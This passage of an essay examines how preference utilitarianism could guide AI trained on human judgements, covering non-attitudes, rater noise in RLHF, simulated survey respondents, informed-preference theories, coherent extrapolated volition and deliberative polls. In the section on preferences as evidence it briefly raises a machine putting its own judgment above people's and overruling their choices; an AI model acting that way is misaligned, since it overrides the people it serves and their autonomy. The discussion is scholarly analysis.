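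Her preference could be defined as the balance of the whole pool. At 60% in favour, she would mildly support the closure. A machine could find this out by asking about this one issue in many different ways and averaging the answers, as Ansolabehere and colleagues did for broad subjects. This seems reasonable as long as the pool stays the same. But somebody has to choose the wordings, and a list with more questions about air than about trade will skew the result. Interviews can also change the pool. Howe and Krosnick report that people are less likely to say they have no opinion when an interviewer raises the same topic a second time, probably because the first interview made them think about it.

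A non-attitude is also different from indifference. Someone who has thought about the closure and doesn't mind either way has equal utilities for the two options, which the utilitarian formula can handle. Someone who has never thought about it may still tick a box, but her answer doesn't provide a number that belongs in the formula.

A resident with no view on the closure may still care a great deal about things it would affect, such as sleeping with the window open or parking near her mother's flat. Questions about these things would probably get steadier answers than a question about traffic policy, and those answers would be closer to what a preference utilitarian wants to know.

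The same difficulty arises in RLHF when raters must choose between two answers on a subject they have never thought about. Suppose 30% of raters firmly prefer answer A and the other 70% choose at random. Then 65% of the choices go to A, and with $\beta = 1$ the reward model gives A a lead of $\ln(0.65/0.35) \approx 0.62$ points. It would give A the same lead if every rater slightly preferred it, so the scores can't distinguish these two cases.

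### Opinions that survive rewording

Some opinions are much more consistent than this. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys that asked Americans about AI in different ways. He left out polls that anyone can sign up for, because they can be very inaccurate. In one such poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, but only 3% did when the Pew Research Center asked a randomly recruited panel.

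The wording affected the percentages. The Pew Research Center offered a middle answer, which 37% of people chose, while 52% said they were more concerned than excited about AI and 9% said they were more excited than concerned. Quinnipiac University asked whether AI would do more good or more harm, and 55% expected more harm while 34% expected more good. But negative answers outnumbered positive ones in all five surveys, and Democrats and Republicans both leaned negative. In Pew's surveys, the share who are more concerned than excited rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2023 and has stayed between 50% and 52% since.

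So an AI could correctly learn from any of these surveys that Americans are more worried than enthusiastic about AI. But it shouldn't conclude that 9% of them are positive, because that figure depends on which answers Pew let people choose.

A steady total doesn't prove that individuals' answers are steady, since people who switch in opposite directions cancel out. Roser's result also fits the sampling theory, which predicts a negative majority under almost any wording if most people's considerations about AI are negative. A general feeling about AI is like the broad leanings that Ansolabehere and colleagues measured. It is weak evidence that the same people have a view on, say, licensing rules for data centres.

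Howe and Krosnick point out that strong attitudes last longer, resist persuasion more and have more influence on what people do. An attitude is more likely to be strong if the person considers it important. A surveyor can ask about importance, or word the question in several ways and see whether the answer changes. The majority-approval rule ignores both kinds of information and counts every "approve" as 1.

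### Simulated respondents

Asking the same people several versions of every question is expensive, so a developer might ask a language model instead. The usual method, known as silicon sampling, is to give the model a description of a person, such as a 45-year-old Republican woman from Ohio, and ask it to answer as she would. The developer repeats this for a sample of descriptions and adds up the answers.

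Early results were encouraging. Argyle and colleagues (2023) used a model to predict how thousands of survey respondents had voted, and it was right about 90% of the time. Park and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, built simulations of people from long interviews with them. The simulations matched people's answers to a large social survey 85% as well as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. The comparison is fair, because we shouldn't expect a simulation to predict a person better than she predicts herself. But it also means that a simulation could score 100% even if people often changed their answers.

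Larger tests have gone less well. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith and colleagues, September 2026) describes Pew's own experiment with "digital twins", simulated versions of survey respondents. The twins gave poor estimates of public opinion and were especially unreliable for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. A companion chapter, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, reports that they also exaggerated the differences between demographic groups and made some answers look almost universal.

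In a 2025 test by the polling company Verasight, quoted in FlowingData's *Real polling asks real people unlike synthetic sampling*, samples simulated by various models missed the real figures for approval of Donald Trump and for voting intentions by 4 to 23 percentage points. The average error was about 8 points for the main demographic groups, and the error was as high as 15 for Black respondents' disapproval of Trump. Morris and Leff (2026), in *Synthetic Sampling Report IV*, found that simulated samples also failed to reproduce people's answers to non-political questions.

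Most of these tests may overstate the models' accuracy, because the models may have read the real results during training. Verasight avoided this problem in *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* by making its forecasts five weeks before the election. It created 1,000 imaginary voters for each of 14 states and had GPT-6 Sol, an OpenAI model, estimate how they would vote. The forecasts had a root-mean-square error of 8.3 points on the margin between the two parties, compared with 6.4 for polling averages from the same day. They picked 9 of the 14 winners, and the polls picked 10. The forecasts were only somewhat less accurate than the polls, and Verasight has an interest in the outcome because it sells surveys of real people. Elections are also an easy case, because so much has been written about how different groups vote.

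Pew found that simulations exaggerate differences between groups. In Verasight's election test, simulations got the direction of most differences right but made them too small. The two used different questions and methods, so both may be correct. If so, no single correction would work for every simulation, and a developer would need to survey real people to find out whether a particular one had made the differences too large or too small.

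*Synthetic replacements for human survey data* tested an older version of ChatGPT by having it simulate respondents who rated social and political groups. According to Verasight's summary, the simulated answers varied far less than real people's, and the same prompt gave different results over three months. So simulated answers can also be unstable, for reasons unrelated to anyone's considerations about the issue.

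The best model in Verasight's 2025 test almost never produced a "don't know" answer, while about 3% of real people gave one. This makes little difference on a question about approval of the president. But on a question like HuffPost's, where 85% of people were unsure, a simulation with the same flaw would supply opinions for most of the population.

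## Can a preference theory say why uninformed preferences should count for less?

A preference can be firm and consistent across interviews but still depend on a mistake. Suppose all 100 residents of the town have thought about closing the main street, and 60 want it closed. But 25 of the 60 wrongly believe that vans will still deliver to the houses and shops there. The plan bans all motor vehicles, and when the 25 learn this, they change sides. The result goes from 60-40 in favour to 65-35 against.

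Under the majority-approval rule, the model outputs "close it", since the rule counts answers as people gave them. Most preference utilitarians would say this gets the town's preferences wrong, but it is hard for them to explain why. If all actual preferences count, the 25 people's mistaken preferences count in full and the majority of 60 wins. If only informed preferences count, the split is 35 to 65, but then something other than preference has decided which preferences matter. Counting only informed preferences is hard to reconcile with Harsanyi's principle of preference autonomy, because the 25 don't yet have the preferences attributed to them.

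### Means and ends

Regan (1985) pressed this problem in *On Preferences and Promises*, a reply to Harsanyi. He began by separating mistakes about means from mistakes about ends. Jones wants to go to Chicago because he thinks his friend Brown lives there, but Brown has moved to Los Angeles. Jones ultimately wants to see Brown, and a trip to Chicago won't achieve that. In a second case, a woman wants above all to achieve something as an artist. She first wanted this as a child because she falsely believed it would please her parents, but she now wants it for its own sake.

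Harsanyi would count only "true" preferences, his name for the informed preferences described earlier. He contrasted them with "manifest" preferences, the ones a person's behaviour shows, which may come from false beliefs, careless reasoning or strong emotion. In the town, adding up true preferences gives the corrected result, assuming that everyone has about the same amount at stake. (He also left out malicious preferences, however well informed, but for a different reason.)

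This is convincing for Jones and for the 25 residents, because the correction serves deeper preferences that they already have. Regan asks why the artist's true preferences should matter at all if they differ from her actual ones, which are the only ultimate preferences she has. It is unclear how she benefits if events satisfy the wants she would have had after careful reflection but not the ones she has.

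Harsanyi could say instead that people would be wise to reflect, so that their actual preferences move closer to their true ones. Regan again asks why. The natural answer is that satisfying misguided desires brings little enjoyment, and reflection frees us to want things we would enjoy more. But reflection doesn't always have this effect: a contented painter of watercolours might learn enough about art to want to paint like Vermeer, and be frustrated for the rest of her life. The answer also makes enjoyment the real good and preferences a means to it. Preference utilitarians reject hedonism, so they can't use enjoyment to decide which preferences to satisfy. Regan thinks reflection is morally required, but that a theory based on preference satisfaction can't explain why.

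### Brandt's therapy and Railton's adviser

Richard Brandt, an American philosopher, proposed a test that applies to ends as well as means. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), he described a procedure he called cognitive psychotherapy, in which a person calls the relevant facts to mind repeatedly, as vividly as possible, and at the moments when they bear on what she wants. He counted a desire as rational if it would survive this procedure and irrational if it would fade. The test is appealing because it doesn't rely on anyone's values. The person gets facts, without praise or blame, and which desires remain is a question for psychology. If the artist's ambition would fade once she saw clearly where it came from, Brandt would discount it.

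One worry is that vividness can change a desire without any new information. A resident who pictured road accidents in detail every morning might lose all desire to drive, although she had known the accident figures for years. Another worry is that the test measures how resistant a desire is to change. A prejudice from early childhood might survive any number of repetitions, and it would then be rational by Brandt's definition.

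Satisfying a preference that someone would have if they were informed can also fail to benefit them if they don't have it now. In *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, Heathwood quotes an example from the philosopher James Griffin, who would want caviar if he had educated his palate. He hasn't, so giving him caviar now does him no favour.

Peter Railton avoids this by considering what Griffin's informed self would want for Griffin as he is now, which is probably something other than caviar. In *Facts, Values, and Norms*, Railton (2003) compares wanting something to finding sugar sweet. Both depend on how the person is made and what the thing is like. But our actual wants are a poor guide to our good, because we often want things we would wish we had never sought if we knew more about them. On Railton's account, a person's good is what he would want himself to want if he considered his present situation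 with full and vivid information and made no errors of reasoning.

In Railton's example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and wants a glass of milk. He doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him feel worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want water, so water is what is good for him. This partly answers Regan. The informed Lonnie is hypothetical, but what he would want depends on facts about the actual Lonnie, such as the state of his body, as Metapsychology's review of Railton's book *Facts, Values, and Norms* explains. Railton's account of morality is similarly based on what people would rationally approve of if they were fully informed and counted the interests of everyone affected equally. In the town's case, that means what people would approve of if they had the corrected figures.

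But the informed self has to be a well-meaning adviser, and nothing in the theory guarantees that. As Heathwood notes, Griffin's informed self might despise anyone with such poor taste and wish him ill. We could stipulate that the adviser wants only what is good for the person he advises. But then, on this theory, what is good for someone is whatever an adviser who wanted what is good for him would want him to have, which is circular.

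### Why should the informed self have authority?

David Enoch argued in *Why Idealize?* (2005) that preference theorists have no justification for consulting an informed self. Sobel's *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009) sets out Enoch's argument and replies to it. Enoch compares preferences to the reading on a watch. Someone who wants to know the time has a reason to check the battery, because there is a correct time and a watch with a flat battery may not show it. But if the time were whatever the watch showed, no reading could be wrong and a new battery would be pointless.

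Preference theorists hold that a person's preferences make things good for her, rather than detect a goodness that was already there. So, Enoch argues, they have no reason to favor the preferences she would form under better conditions. If they do so anyway, they are probably adjusting the theory to produce answers they already think are right.

Sobel, who defends theories of this kind, replies that a person can be right or wrong about what her options are like. In a careful test of which ice cream flavour someone likes best, she might cleanse her palate between flavours, come equally hungry to each tasting and vary the order. The test's designers don't need a view about which flavour she ought to like. They only want her verdict to be about the ice cream. Similarly, a desire based on a false picture of an option is, in a sense, a desire for something else. The informed self has a "perfect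 forecast" of each option, a phrase Sobel takes from the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick.

Sobel also denies that a person must actually have a preference for it to be her own. When visitors to a town ask the locals which restaurants are good, nobody thinks the preferences the visitors form on hearing the answer are alien to them. A parent who tells a child to try something because the child might like it is appealing to the child's own tastes.

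This seems the best answer to Enoch. It fits the town well, because the 25 wanted a street with deliveries and no traffic, which was never an option. But this answer justifies less than Harsanyi and Brandt wanted. The artist may know exactly what an artist's life is like and be wrong only about why she first wanted it, in which case her forecast is already accurate. Sobel also grants that a theory like his is more contentious outside matters of taste. A resident who wants to close the street because she thinks cars have taken an unfair share of it isn't trying to predict an experience.

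### How much would the informed self have to know?

Correcting a single mistake may not be enough. Suppose the council also plans to build a depot at the end of the street, from which cargo bikes will take parcels to every door. When the 25 hear about the vans they turn against the closure, and when they hear about the depot they support it again:

| What the 25 know | For closing | Against |
| --- | --- | --- |
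| Neither fact | 60 | 40 |
| No vans | 35 | 65 |
| No vans, but a depot | 60 | 40 |

Learning the cost of the depot might change their minds again. So better-informed preferences aren't always closer to fully informed ones, and a theory has to specify which facts the informed self knows. Limiting them to "the relevant facts" doesn't help much without a definition of relevance. If a fact is relevant whenever dwelling on it would change the person's preference, the pictures of road accidents are relevant too. If it is relevant only when it ought to change her preference, the theory needs a standard of good reasons that doesn't come from preferences.

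The philosopher Don Loeb considered counting only the facts known to science in the person's own day. According to the writer Gwern's *Against utilitarianism*, Loeb rejected this because it would make what is good for someone depend on what scientists happened to know. On that view, cigarettes would have been good for a contented smoker until researchers linked them with cancer.

Sobel (1994) argues in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* that we can't avoid the problem of selection by giving the informed self all the facts. To judge between all the lives a person could lead, the informed self must know what each is like from the inside, and some experiences can be known only by having them. If it lives the lives one after another and remembers them all, its memories of earlier kisses will keep it from finding out what a first kiss is like for someone who has never kissed anyone. If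 it instead forgets each life before starting the next and gets all the memories back at the end, it will have verdicts from people with different outlooks and will still need some outlook from which to compare them.

Connie Rosati made two related arguments in 1995, which Norlin (1995) summarised in a review. The first is that becoming fully informed might turn someone into a person whose advice she has no reason to take. Consider a woman who freely tells her friends about their faults. To understand how much this hurts them, her fully informed self must be able to empathise with them, which the woman may be unable to do. If she doesn't care about what her informed self cares about, the advice may move her no more than the tastes of an imaginary chocolate-loving self would move someone who hates chocolate.

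Rosati's second argument is that there may be no such adviser. A life of sympathy and a life of obtuseness each develop some sensibilities and stifle others, so choosing between them is unlike choosing between two flavours of ice cream. To appreciate both lives, the adviser would have to be so changeable that they would have no stable personality from which to prefer either.

Several replies lower the standard the adviser has to meet. Gwern rejects the assumption that the adviser must never make a mistake. One reader commented that we can easily compare at least some lives, such as a day with a good book and a day of being beaten up by angry baboons. Another suggested that when different informed versions of a person would recommend different lives, we should say that neither life is better for her. Norlin points out that Rosati's arguments work only against full information, and not against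 a theory on which the adviser knows as much as the person herself is capable of knowing. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, argues for a similar limit, since an informed self can reasonably want someone to want only what it could get her to want by giving her information.

A different reply addresses Rosati's worry that the informed self is somebody else. In the thesis *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu (1997) proposes counting a person's ideals among her present motives. If the woman who criticises her friends wishes she were kinder, that wish gives a kinder self's advice some authority for her, which it would lack if she were happy as she is.

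These replies are enough for most policy questions. People can learn that vans won't be allowed on the main street without comparing experiences such as first kisses. But the less the informed self knows, the more informed preferences resemble the considered preferences that people form by reading and talking, and the more it matters who selects the facts. In 2009, Sobel himself still called informed-desire accounts the most plausible ones available.

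### Counting actual desires after all

Heathwood (2005), in *The Problem of Defective Desires*, takes the other side of the dilemma. He counts actual desires, however ill-informed, and argues that this is harmless as long as we count only intrinsic desires, the things a person wants for their own sake. A person's welfare is the total strength of the intrinsic desires that are satisfied, minus the total strength of those that are frustrated:

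$$W = \sum_{d\ \text{satisfied}} s_d \; - \sum_{d\ \text{frustrated}} s_d$$

where $s_d$ is the strength of desire $d$.

A thirsty man wants to drink from a river, not knowing that it is polluted. Heathwood agrees that drinking would be bad for him overall, because he would be ill for days and unable to do many other things he wants to do. The formula already gives that result. It also implies that quenching his thirst is good in itself, which sounds wrong until we set aside the consequences. If he were going to die in a few minutes, before the illness could start, he would be better off having drunk. So drinking is bad for him overall because it frustrates his other actual desires, not because his desire to drink is defective.

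In the town, suppose each of the 25 wants two things for their own sake, a quiet street with strength 2 and the convenience of deliveries to the door with strength 5. They expected the closure to give them both, for a total of 7. In fact it would give them quiet but take away deliveries, for a total of 2 − 5 = −3. Leaving the street open gives them deliveries without quiet, or 5 − 2 = 3. The closure is therefore worse for them by 6, whatever they told the surveyor. If each of the 35 other supporters would gain 6 from the closure and each of the 40 opponents would lose 6, the sum is 35 × 6 − 65 × 6 = −180. The street should therefore stay open, as it should on Harsanyi's and Railton's views, but this calculation doesn't depend on what an informed self would want.

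It also avoids having to guess what the informed self would want. In Heathwood's later survey, a man longs for a slice of cherry pie, unaware that he has developed an allergy to it. Theories of informed desire depend on the assumption that he would lose his appetite if he knew about the allergy. Perhaps he wouldn't, but eating the pie would still frustrate his desires to feel well and go hiking.

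Heathwood adds that a desire counts as satisfied only if the person still has it when she gets what she wanted. So if someone orders a gadget after a late-night infomercial and stops wanting it as soon as she has it, her desire isn't satisfied. But if she remains pleased with it and didn't overspend, Heathwood says that she is better off, and that it doesn't matter that marketing created the desire.

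All this depends on distinguishing intrinsic desires from desires for means, which is difficult, according to a footnote in *Desire and motivation in desire theories of well-being*. A resident may want a quiet street partly for its own sake and partly because she sleeps badly. Heathwood's survey gives the example of a father who wants his son to get straight As. The report card seems to be good news for the father even if he wanted the grades only as a means to something else. Heathwood (2019) later drew a different line in *Which Desires Are Relevant To Well-being?*. He counts only the things a person is genuinely attracted to, and leaves out those she is merely disposed to pursue.

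Heathwood's theory does not correct mistakes about ends, because he denies that they are mistakes about welfare. The artist's ambition counts in full unless it conflicts with other things she wants. In John Rawls's example, a man's only wish is to spend his days counting blades of grass in parks, and that wish counts in full too. Heathwood thinks this man may be well off even though his life contains nothing excellent, and that we recoil because we care about excellence as well as welfare.

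That is a reasonable thing to say about welfare, but preference utilitarians can't make much use of it. Heathwood suggests that something being good for one person doesn't by itself give everyone else a reason to bring it about, whereas utilitarians think it does. An AI that added up $W$ across people would have to give the grass counter's desire as much weight as an equally strong desire to cure a disease. Heathwood also says that the simple theory he defends is probably false, for the unrelated reason that it counts desires about remote matters that never affect the person's life, such as a passing wish that a stranger on a train will do well.

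### Preferences as evidence

Both sides of the dilemma assume that welfare consists in satisfying preferences. Daniel Hausman and Michael McPherson rejected that assumption in 2009. In their view, preferences are evidence of what is good for people, and good evidence when people are choosing for their own benefit, know the relevant facts and judge well. A preference based on a mistake deserves less weight because it is worse evidence. Enoch's objection doesn't apply here, because the view accepts that what is good for people is independent of their preferences.

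Economists, too, once treated people's desires as a sign of their welfare. According to Heathwood's survey, A. C. Pigou in 1920 took welfare to consist of states of consciousness and estimated it indirectly from people's desires, measured in money. Later economists dropped the states of consciousness and took welfare to consist of satisfying desires.

On the evidential view, the answers of the 25 in the town are poor evidence about what would be good for them, and a planner should find out why they answered as they did. The view can also handle the artist and the grass counter, at least in principle, because it allows that someone may be wrong about what is worth wanting. But it then needs an account of what preferences are evidence of, which preference utilitarians hoped to do without. Hausman and McPherson thought a full theory of welfare wasn't necessary, because people know enough about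 what makes lives go well to tell when preferences are a reliable guide. This seems true of allergies and delivery vans, but less clearly true of whether to be an artist. An official or a machine that put its own judgment above people's could overrule them on such matters, which Harsanyi's principle of preference autonomy was meant to prevent.

The difference matters for machines that learn from human choices. Russell's machine treats choices as evidence of preferences. Hausman and McPherson's view adds another step, because the preferences may themselves be misleading evidence of welfare. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make a similar point about AI alignment, arguing that the preferences developers collect may not track people's welfare. Preferences can be consistent even when they rest entirely on false beliefs, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that the standard theory of rational choice doesn't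 specify which preferences are acceptable.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

In 2004, Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed having a machine work out people's informed preferences. His *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* starts with an example of a mistake about means. One of two boxes contains a diamond, and you choose box A because you guess that the diamond is there. It is actually in box B. You decided on A, but in a sense you want B, and Yudkowsky calls this want your volition.

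He then extends the idea to a superintelligent machine that would work out what people would want if they knew more, reasoned faster and were more like the people they wish to be. It would act where these extrapolated wishes agree and hold back where they conflict. Yudkowsky was aware that some extrapolations go much further than others. You would accept the correction about the diamond at once, but might need years of education to understand why your extrapolated self wants some other things.

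The proposal supplies the facts and careful reasoning that Harsanyi asked for, and its reference to the people we wish to be gives ideals much the same role as Beaulieu gives them. A superintelligence might also know enough to carry out what is only a thought experiment for Railton, which would make it easier to find out what an informed self wants. But this knowledge wouldn't answer Rosati's argument that a single adviser can't appreciate every life, or her doubt about whether the advice has any authority.

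Baum objects that reflection can lead to worse views. His example is the philosopher David Benatar, who concluded after careful thought that it is wrong to have children. Benatar believes that bringing people into existence can harm them but can't benefit them, which implies that humanity should die out. Presumably he didn't think so before he took up moral philosophy. Baum thinks Benatar's earlier, unreflective views were probably better, and that philosophers are especially prone to follow an intuition to an extreme conclusion.

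One philosopher wouldn't decide the outcome, since Yudkowsky's machine is designed to find wishes on which people agree. Baum accepts that Benatar's view is probably a minority one even among philosophers, and that nobody knows how often reflection makes people's views worse. But his objection also raises a problem of principle, because calling Benatar's conclusion worse requires a standard other than what people would want on reflection. Someone who thinks that extrapolated volition defines what is right has no such standard, and would have to accept human extinction if that were the result. Anyone who would reject that result is treating extrapolation only as evidence of what is right, much as Hausman and McPherson treat preferences as evidence.

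The designers would also have to choose how to extrapolate. Yudkowsky wanted to know what people would want if they "had grown up farther together", because he expected living among others to make them nicer. Baum replies that groups suffer from groupthink and favour their own members, and that many of the best moral philosophers worked largely alone. If the town's 100 residents would reach one view by reflecting alone and another by reflecting together, their present preferences may not determine which view counts as theirs. The designers would also have to decide how long the process runs and what to do with any remaining contradictions.

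Carlsmith argues in *On the limits of idealized values* that, without strong assumptions about the facts, no idealised version of a person provides a privileged standard of value. A person can be mistaken about how to get what she already values. Beyond that, she can give various processes and hypothetical selves different degrees of authority, but how much she gives each is partly a choice about who to become.

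### Which mistakes can a preference theory correct?

The mistake about the vans is easy to correct, because doing so requires only that the 25 want deliveries more than they want quiet. Under every theory above, the closure would be bad for them. Many mistakes about policy are probably of this kind, because people mostly support policies for the effects they expect.

Another resident supports the closure because she looks forward to café tables under her window. She is right that they will come, but she will hate the noise. She has misjudged an end, and preference theories can still account for this mistake. On Sobel's view, she wanted the tables as she imagined them. On Heathwood's, she will no longer want the tables once they are there, so they won't satisfy any of her desires, and they will frustrate her desire for sleep.

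Suppose a third resident wants a street without cars because her parents taught her, falsely, that drivers are bad people. She no longer believes this, but she still dislikes cars and would be delighted if they were gone. Heathwood would count her desire in full. Brandt would count it only if she would still have it after therapy. She has no further preference that could decide between the two views, so a preference theory can describe her case but can't determine whether her desire is a mistake. Someone who has stopped wanting what she could never have presents a similar problem.

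A fourth resident has never owned a car and is indifferent to cars. If she studied the subject for a year, she would campaign passionately for public transport and be miserable whenever she saw a traffic jam. Whether that passion should count now depends on whether she wants to become that person, and she may have no view about it.

All of these residents except the fourth told the surveyor they approve of the closure. A model trained only on their answers can't tell which of their mistakes a preference theory can correct. To do that, it would need information about what each of them wanted the closure for.

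## How far would public opinion move if people were better informed?

In this invented example, learning about the vans turned the town's majority against the closure. Real opinion may be less sensitive to facts. Political scientists use the term "information effect" for the difference between a public's measured opinion and the opinion it would have if well informed. They estimate it in two ways. One is to use an ordinary survey to predict what people would say if everyone knew as much as the best-informed respondents. The other is to survey a sample of the public, inform its members, let them discuss the issue, and survey them again.

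Many people know little about politics. *Collective Preferences in Democratic Politics* (Althaus 2003) lists 18 questions about politics from the 1992 American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey. Most respondents (88%) could identify Dan Quayle as the vice president, but only 26% knew that Tom Foley was Speaker of the House, and only 59% knew that Bill Clinton was more in favour of abortion rights than George Bush. The best-informed quarter of respondents got 15.6 answers right on average, and the least-informed quarter got 2.5.

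### Simulating an informed public

It would be easy to count only the answers of well-informed people. But they differ from everyone else in other ways too, for instance by being richer on average, so their answers don't show what the rest of the public would think if it knew more. The statistical method tries to separate knowledge from these other differences. In a simple version, the researcher fits an equation to the survey:

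$$\ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 K_i + \beta_2 D_i + \beta_3 K_i D_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability that person $i$ supports the policy, $K_i$ is the person's score on a knowledge test, scaled from 0 to 1, and $D_i$ is a demographic characteristic. (Real models include many of these.) The last term allows knowledge to affect different groups differently, which it should if the groups have different interests. The researcher then keeps everyone's demographics as they are, sets everyone's knowledge to the maximum, and averages the predictions:

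$$\hat{P}_{\text{informed}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i p_i(K_i = 1)$$

Suppose the town has 60 tenants ($D = 1$) and 40 homeowners ($D = 0$), and each resident knows either a lot about the closure ($K = 1$) or very little ($K = 0$). The fitted coefficients are about 0.41, −1.25, 0.98 and 0.27. The equation then predicts that 60% of well-informed tenants and 80% of poorly informed tenants support the closure, compared with 30% of well-informed homeowners and 60% of poorly informed homeowners.

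| Residents | Number | For closing, as surveyed | For closing, if all were well informed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Well-informed tenants | 15 | 9 | 9 |
| Other tenants | 45 | 36 | 27 |
| Well-informed owners | 30 | 9 | 9 |
| Other owners | 10 | 6 | 3 |
| Total | 100 | 60 | 48 |

The information effect is 12 points, enough to give the other side the majority. Only 18 of the 45 people who are already well informed (40%) support the closure. That figure is too low an estimate for the town, because two thirds of them are owners.

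*Information Effects in Collective Preferences* (Althaus 1998) applied this method to policy questions from the 1988 and 1992 election studies. It found that gaps in knowledge can significantly distort measured opinion, making the public look more progressive on some issues and more conservative on others than it would if everyone were equally well informed. In a sceptical review of Althaus's work, the political scientist Robert Erikson summarised the economic results as showing that an informed public would favour free markets more and government services less, but would also be more willing to pay taxes. In his summary, opinions on redistribution would move furthest to the right among the poor, which would reduce the differences between classes.

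Erikson remarked that this was far from what liberal reformers have in mind. The economist Bryan Caplan, who quotes him in Econlib's *Erikson, Althaus, and Why I'm Grateful to be in Econ*, takes the remark as a sign that political scientists distrust such findings for being too conservative. That would be a bad reason. A better one is that a prediction about what poor people would think if they were well informed depends on the few poor people who already are, and they may be unusual. In the town, the predictions for 45 tenants come from the answers of 15 well-informed tenants.

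Those 15 may differ from their neighbours in ways the survey didn't measure. Perhaps they grew up in better-off families, or are the sort of people who read council papers and dislike sudden change. If they oppose the closure because they are cautious, giving the other tenants the same facts wouldn't make them oppose it too, but the equation would still count the difference as an effect of knowledge. Researchers can control for class as far as income and education capture it, but political surveys rarely measure personality well. People who follow politics closely also know better what their own party thinks, so a simulated informed opinion may partly reflect closer agreement with the party's position.

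An experiment avoids this problem because the researcher randomly assigns the information. Gilens (2001), in *Political Ignorance and Collective Policy Preferences*, combined ordinary surveys with experiments of this kind. He found that specific facts, such as whether the crime rate had gone up or down and how much of the federal budget went on foreign aid, significantly changed people's political judgements. Tests of general political knowledge did not adequately capture this effect, since someone can know who the Speaker of the House is and still greatly overestimate the foreign aid budget. Specific facts had the most influence on people with the most general knowledge, presumably because they were better able to apply them. So the well-informed public in Althaus's simulation might change its mind again if it learned the facts about each policy.

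### When do errors cancel out?

Some political scientists think that widespread ignorance does little harm to the overall result. Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro argued in *The Rational Public* (1992) that the errors of ill-informed people are more or less random. In a large survey they would cancel out and leave the opinions of people who know what they want. Suppose a share $s$ of the public has a real opinion, a share $p$ of those people support a policy, and everyone else answers by tossing a coin. Measured support is then

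$$sp + \frac{1-s}{2}$$

With $s = 0.3$ and $p = 0.7$, the coin-tossers reduce the majority from 70% to 56% but don't reverse it. A designer can still tell from the result which side is ahead, but it understates the lead.

Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician, made a related argument. If each voter is more likely than not to pick the right option, and they choose independently, a majority becomes more reliable as the number of voters grows. When each voter has a 55% chance of being right, a majority of 101 voters is right about 84% of the time, and a majority of 1,001 is right more than 99.9% of the time. But if each has a 45% chance, a majority of 1,001 is almost certain to be wrong. The argument also assumes that one option is right for everybody, which doesn't fit a dispute in which tenants and owners want different things.

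Errors don't cancel out if they lean in one direction. The 25 residents who were wrong about the vans all made the same mistake, so their errors added up. Even a modest lean can erase a majority. In the example with $s = 0.3$, if 41% of the people without a real opinion say yes, instead of 50%, measured support falls to 49.7%.

Althaus emphasises the less obvious problem that some groups know much more than others. Suppose all 60 tenants would support the closure if they understood it, and all 40 owners would oppose it. Only 6 tenants and 24 owners understand it, and the rest of each group guesses, splitting evenly. In the survey, 33 tenants and 8 owners favour the closure, so it loses by 41 to 59, although an informed town would approve it by 60 to 40. The guesses favoured neither side, and the owners won because more of them understood the closure.

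If the survey offers "no opinion" and everyone who would have guessed chooses it, the closure loses by 6 to 24, which is even further from informed opinion. Althaus finds that ill-informed people in real surveys choose "no opinion" more often and answer more randomly when they do answer. Since well-informed people tend to be better off, a poll that gives every respondent one vote can still give affluent people more influence.

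Defenders of the public commonly reply that people can get by with shortcuts, such as following a politician they trust, or that people form a judgement when they hear the facts and then forget the facts, in which case a knowledge test underrates them. Both replies are plausible, but Althaus points out that the evidence for them comes mostly from experiments on a few issues. His simulations provide a broader test. If shortcuts worked well enough, people with the same demographics would give roughly the same answers whatever they scored on the knowledge test, and simulated opinion would match measured opinion. The two often differ, although the objection about unmeasured differences applies here too.

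### Deliberative polls

The political scientist James Fishkin proposed the deliberative poll as a way to find out what the public would think if it were better informed. Organisers survey a random sample of the public, then give participants briefing material with arguments for and against each proposal. The participants discuss the proposals in small groups, question a panel of experts, and answer the survey again. Fishkin and Luskin (2005) set standards for the discussion in *Experimenting with a Democratic Ideal*. For example, participants should support their arguments with reasonably accurate facts and hear the arguments on the other side.

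Opinions may change between the two surveys for other reasons, such as events in the news. Organisers therefore often give both surveys to a control group that doesn't deliberate, and subtract the controls' change from the participants':

$$(\text{after} - \text{before})_{\text{participants}} - (\text{after} - \text{before})_{\text{controls}}$$

*Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) compared changes in opinion between participants and controls in a deliberative poll about AI chatbots that Stanford ran with Meta in 2023. For example, if support for a proposal rose from 50% to 62% among participants and from 50% to 54% among controls, the estimated effect of deliberating would be 8 points.

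*Considered Opinions* (Luskin, Fishkin and Jowell, 2002) describes the first deliberative poll, held in Britain in 1994. About 300 people spent a weekend discussing crime and questioning experts and politicians from the three main parties. The share who thought that sending more offenders to prison was an effective way to fight crime fell from 57% before the weekend to 38% afterwards. Opinion on the other questions didn't always move that far.

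Stanford has since run several deliberative polls on AI. *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, October 2025) covered proposals from a Colorado law on algorithms that make or inform decisions about people, such as those in hiring, housing and healthcare. Participants discussed what developers of these systems and companies that use them should be legally responsible for. The national sample had 202 participants and 273 controls, and a separate Colorado sample had 52 participants and 67 controls.

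Samples of this size can reveal only large effects. When opinion is evenly split, chance alone can easily produce a difference of 9 percentage points between the final answers of the national participants and their controls, or 18 points for Colorado. Comparing each person's answers before and after can reduce this uncertainty, but only if people's answers are fairly stable to begin with. These figures also understate the uncertainty, because people who talk in the same group influence one another, so their answers are less independent than those of strangers.

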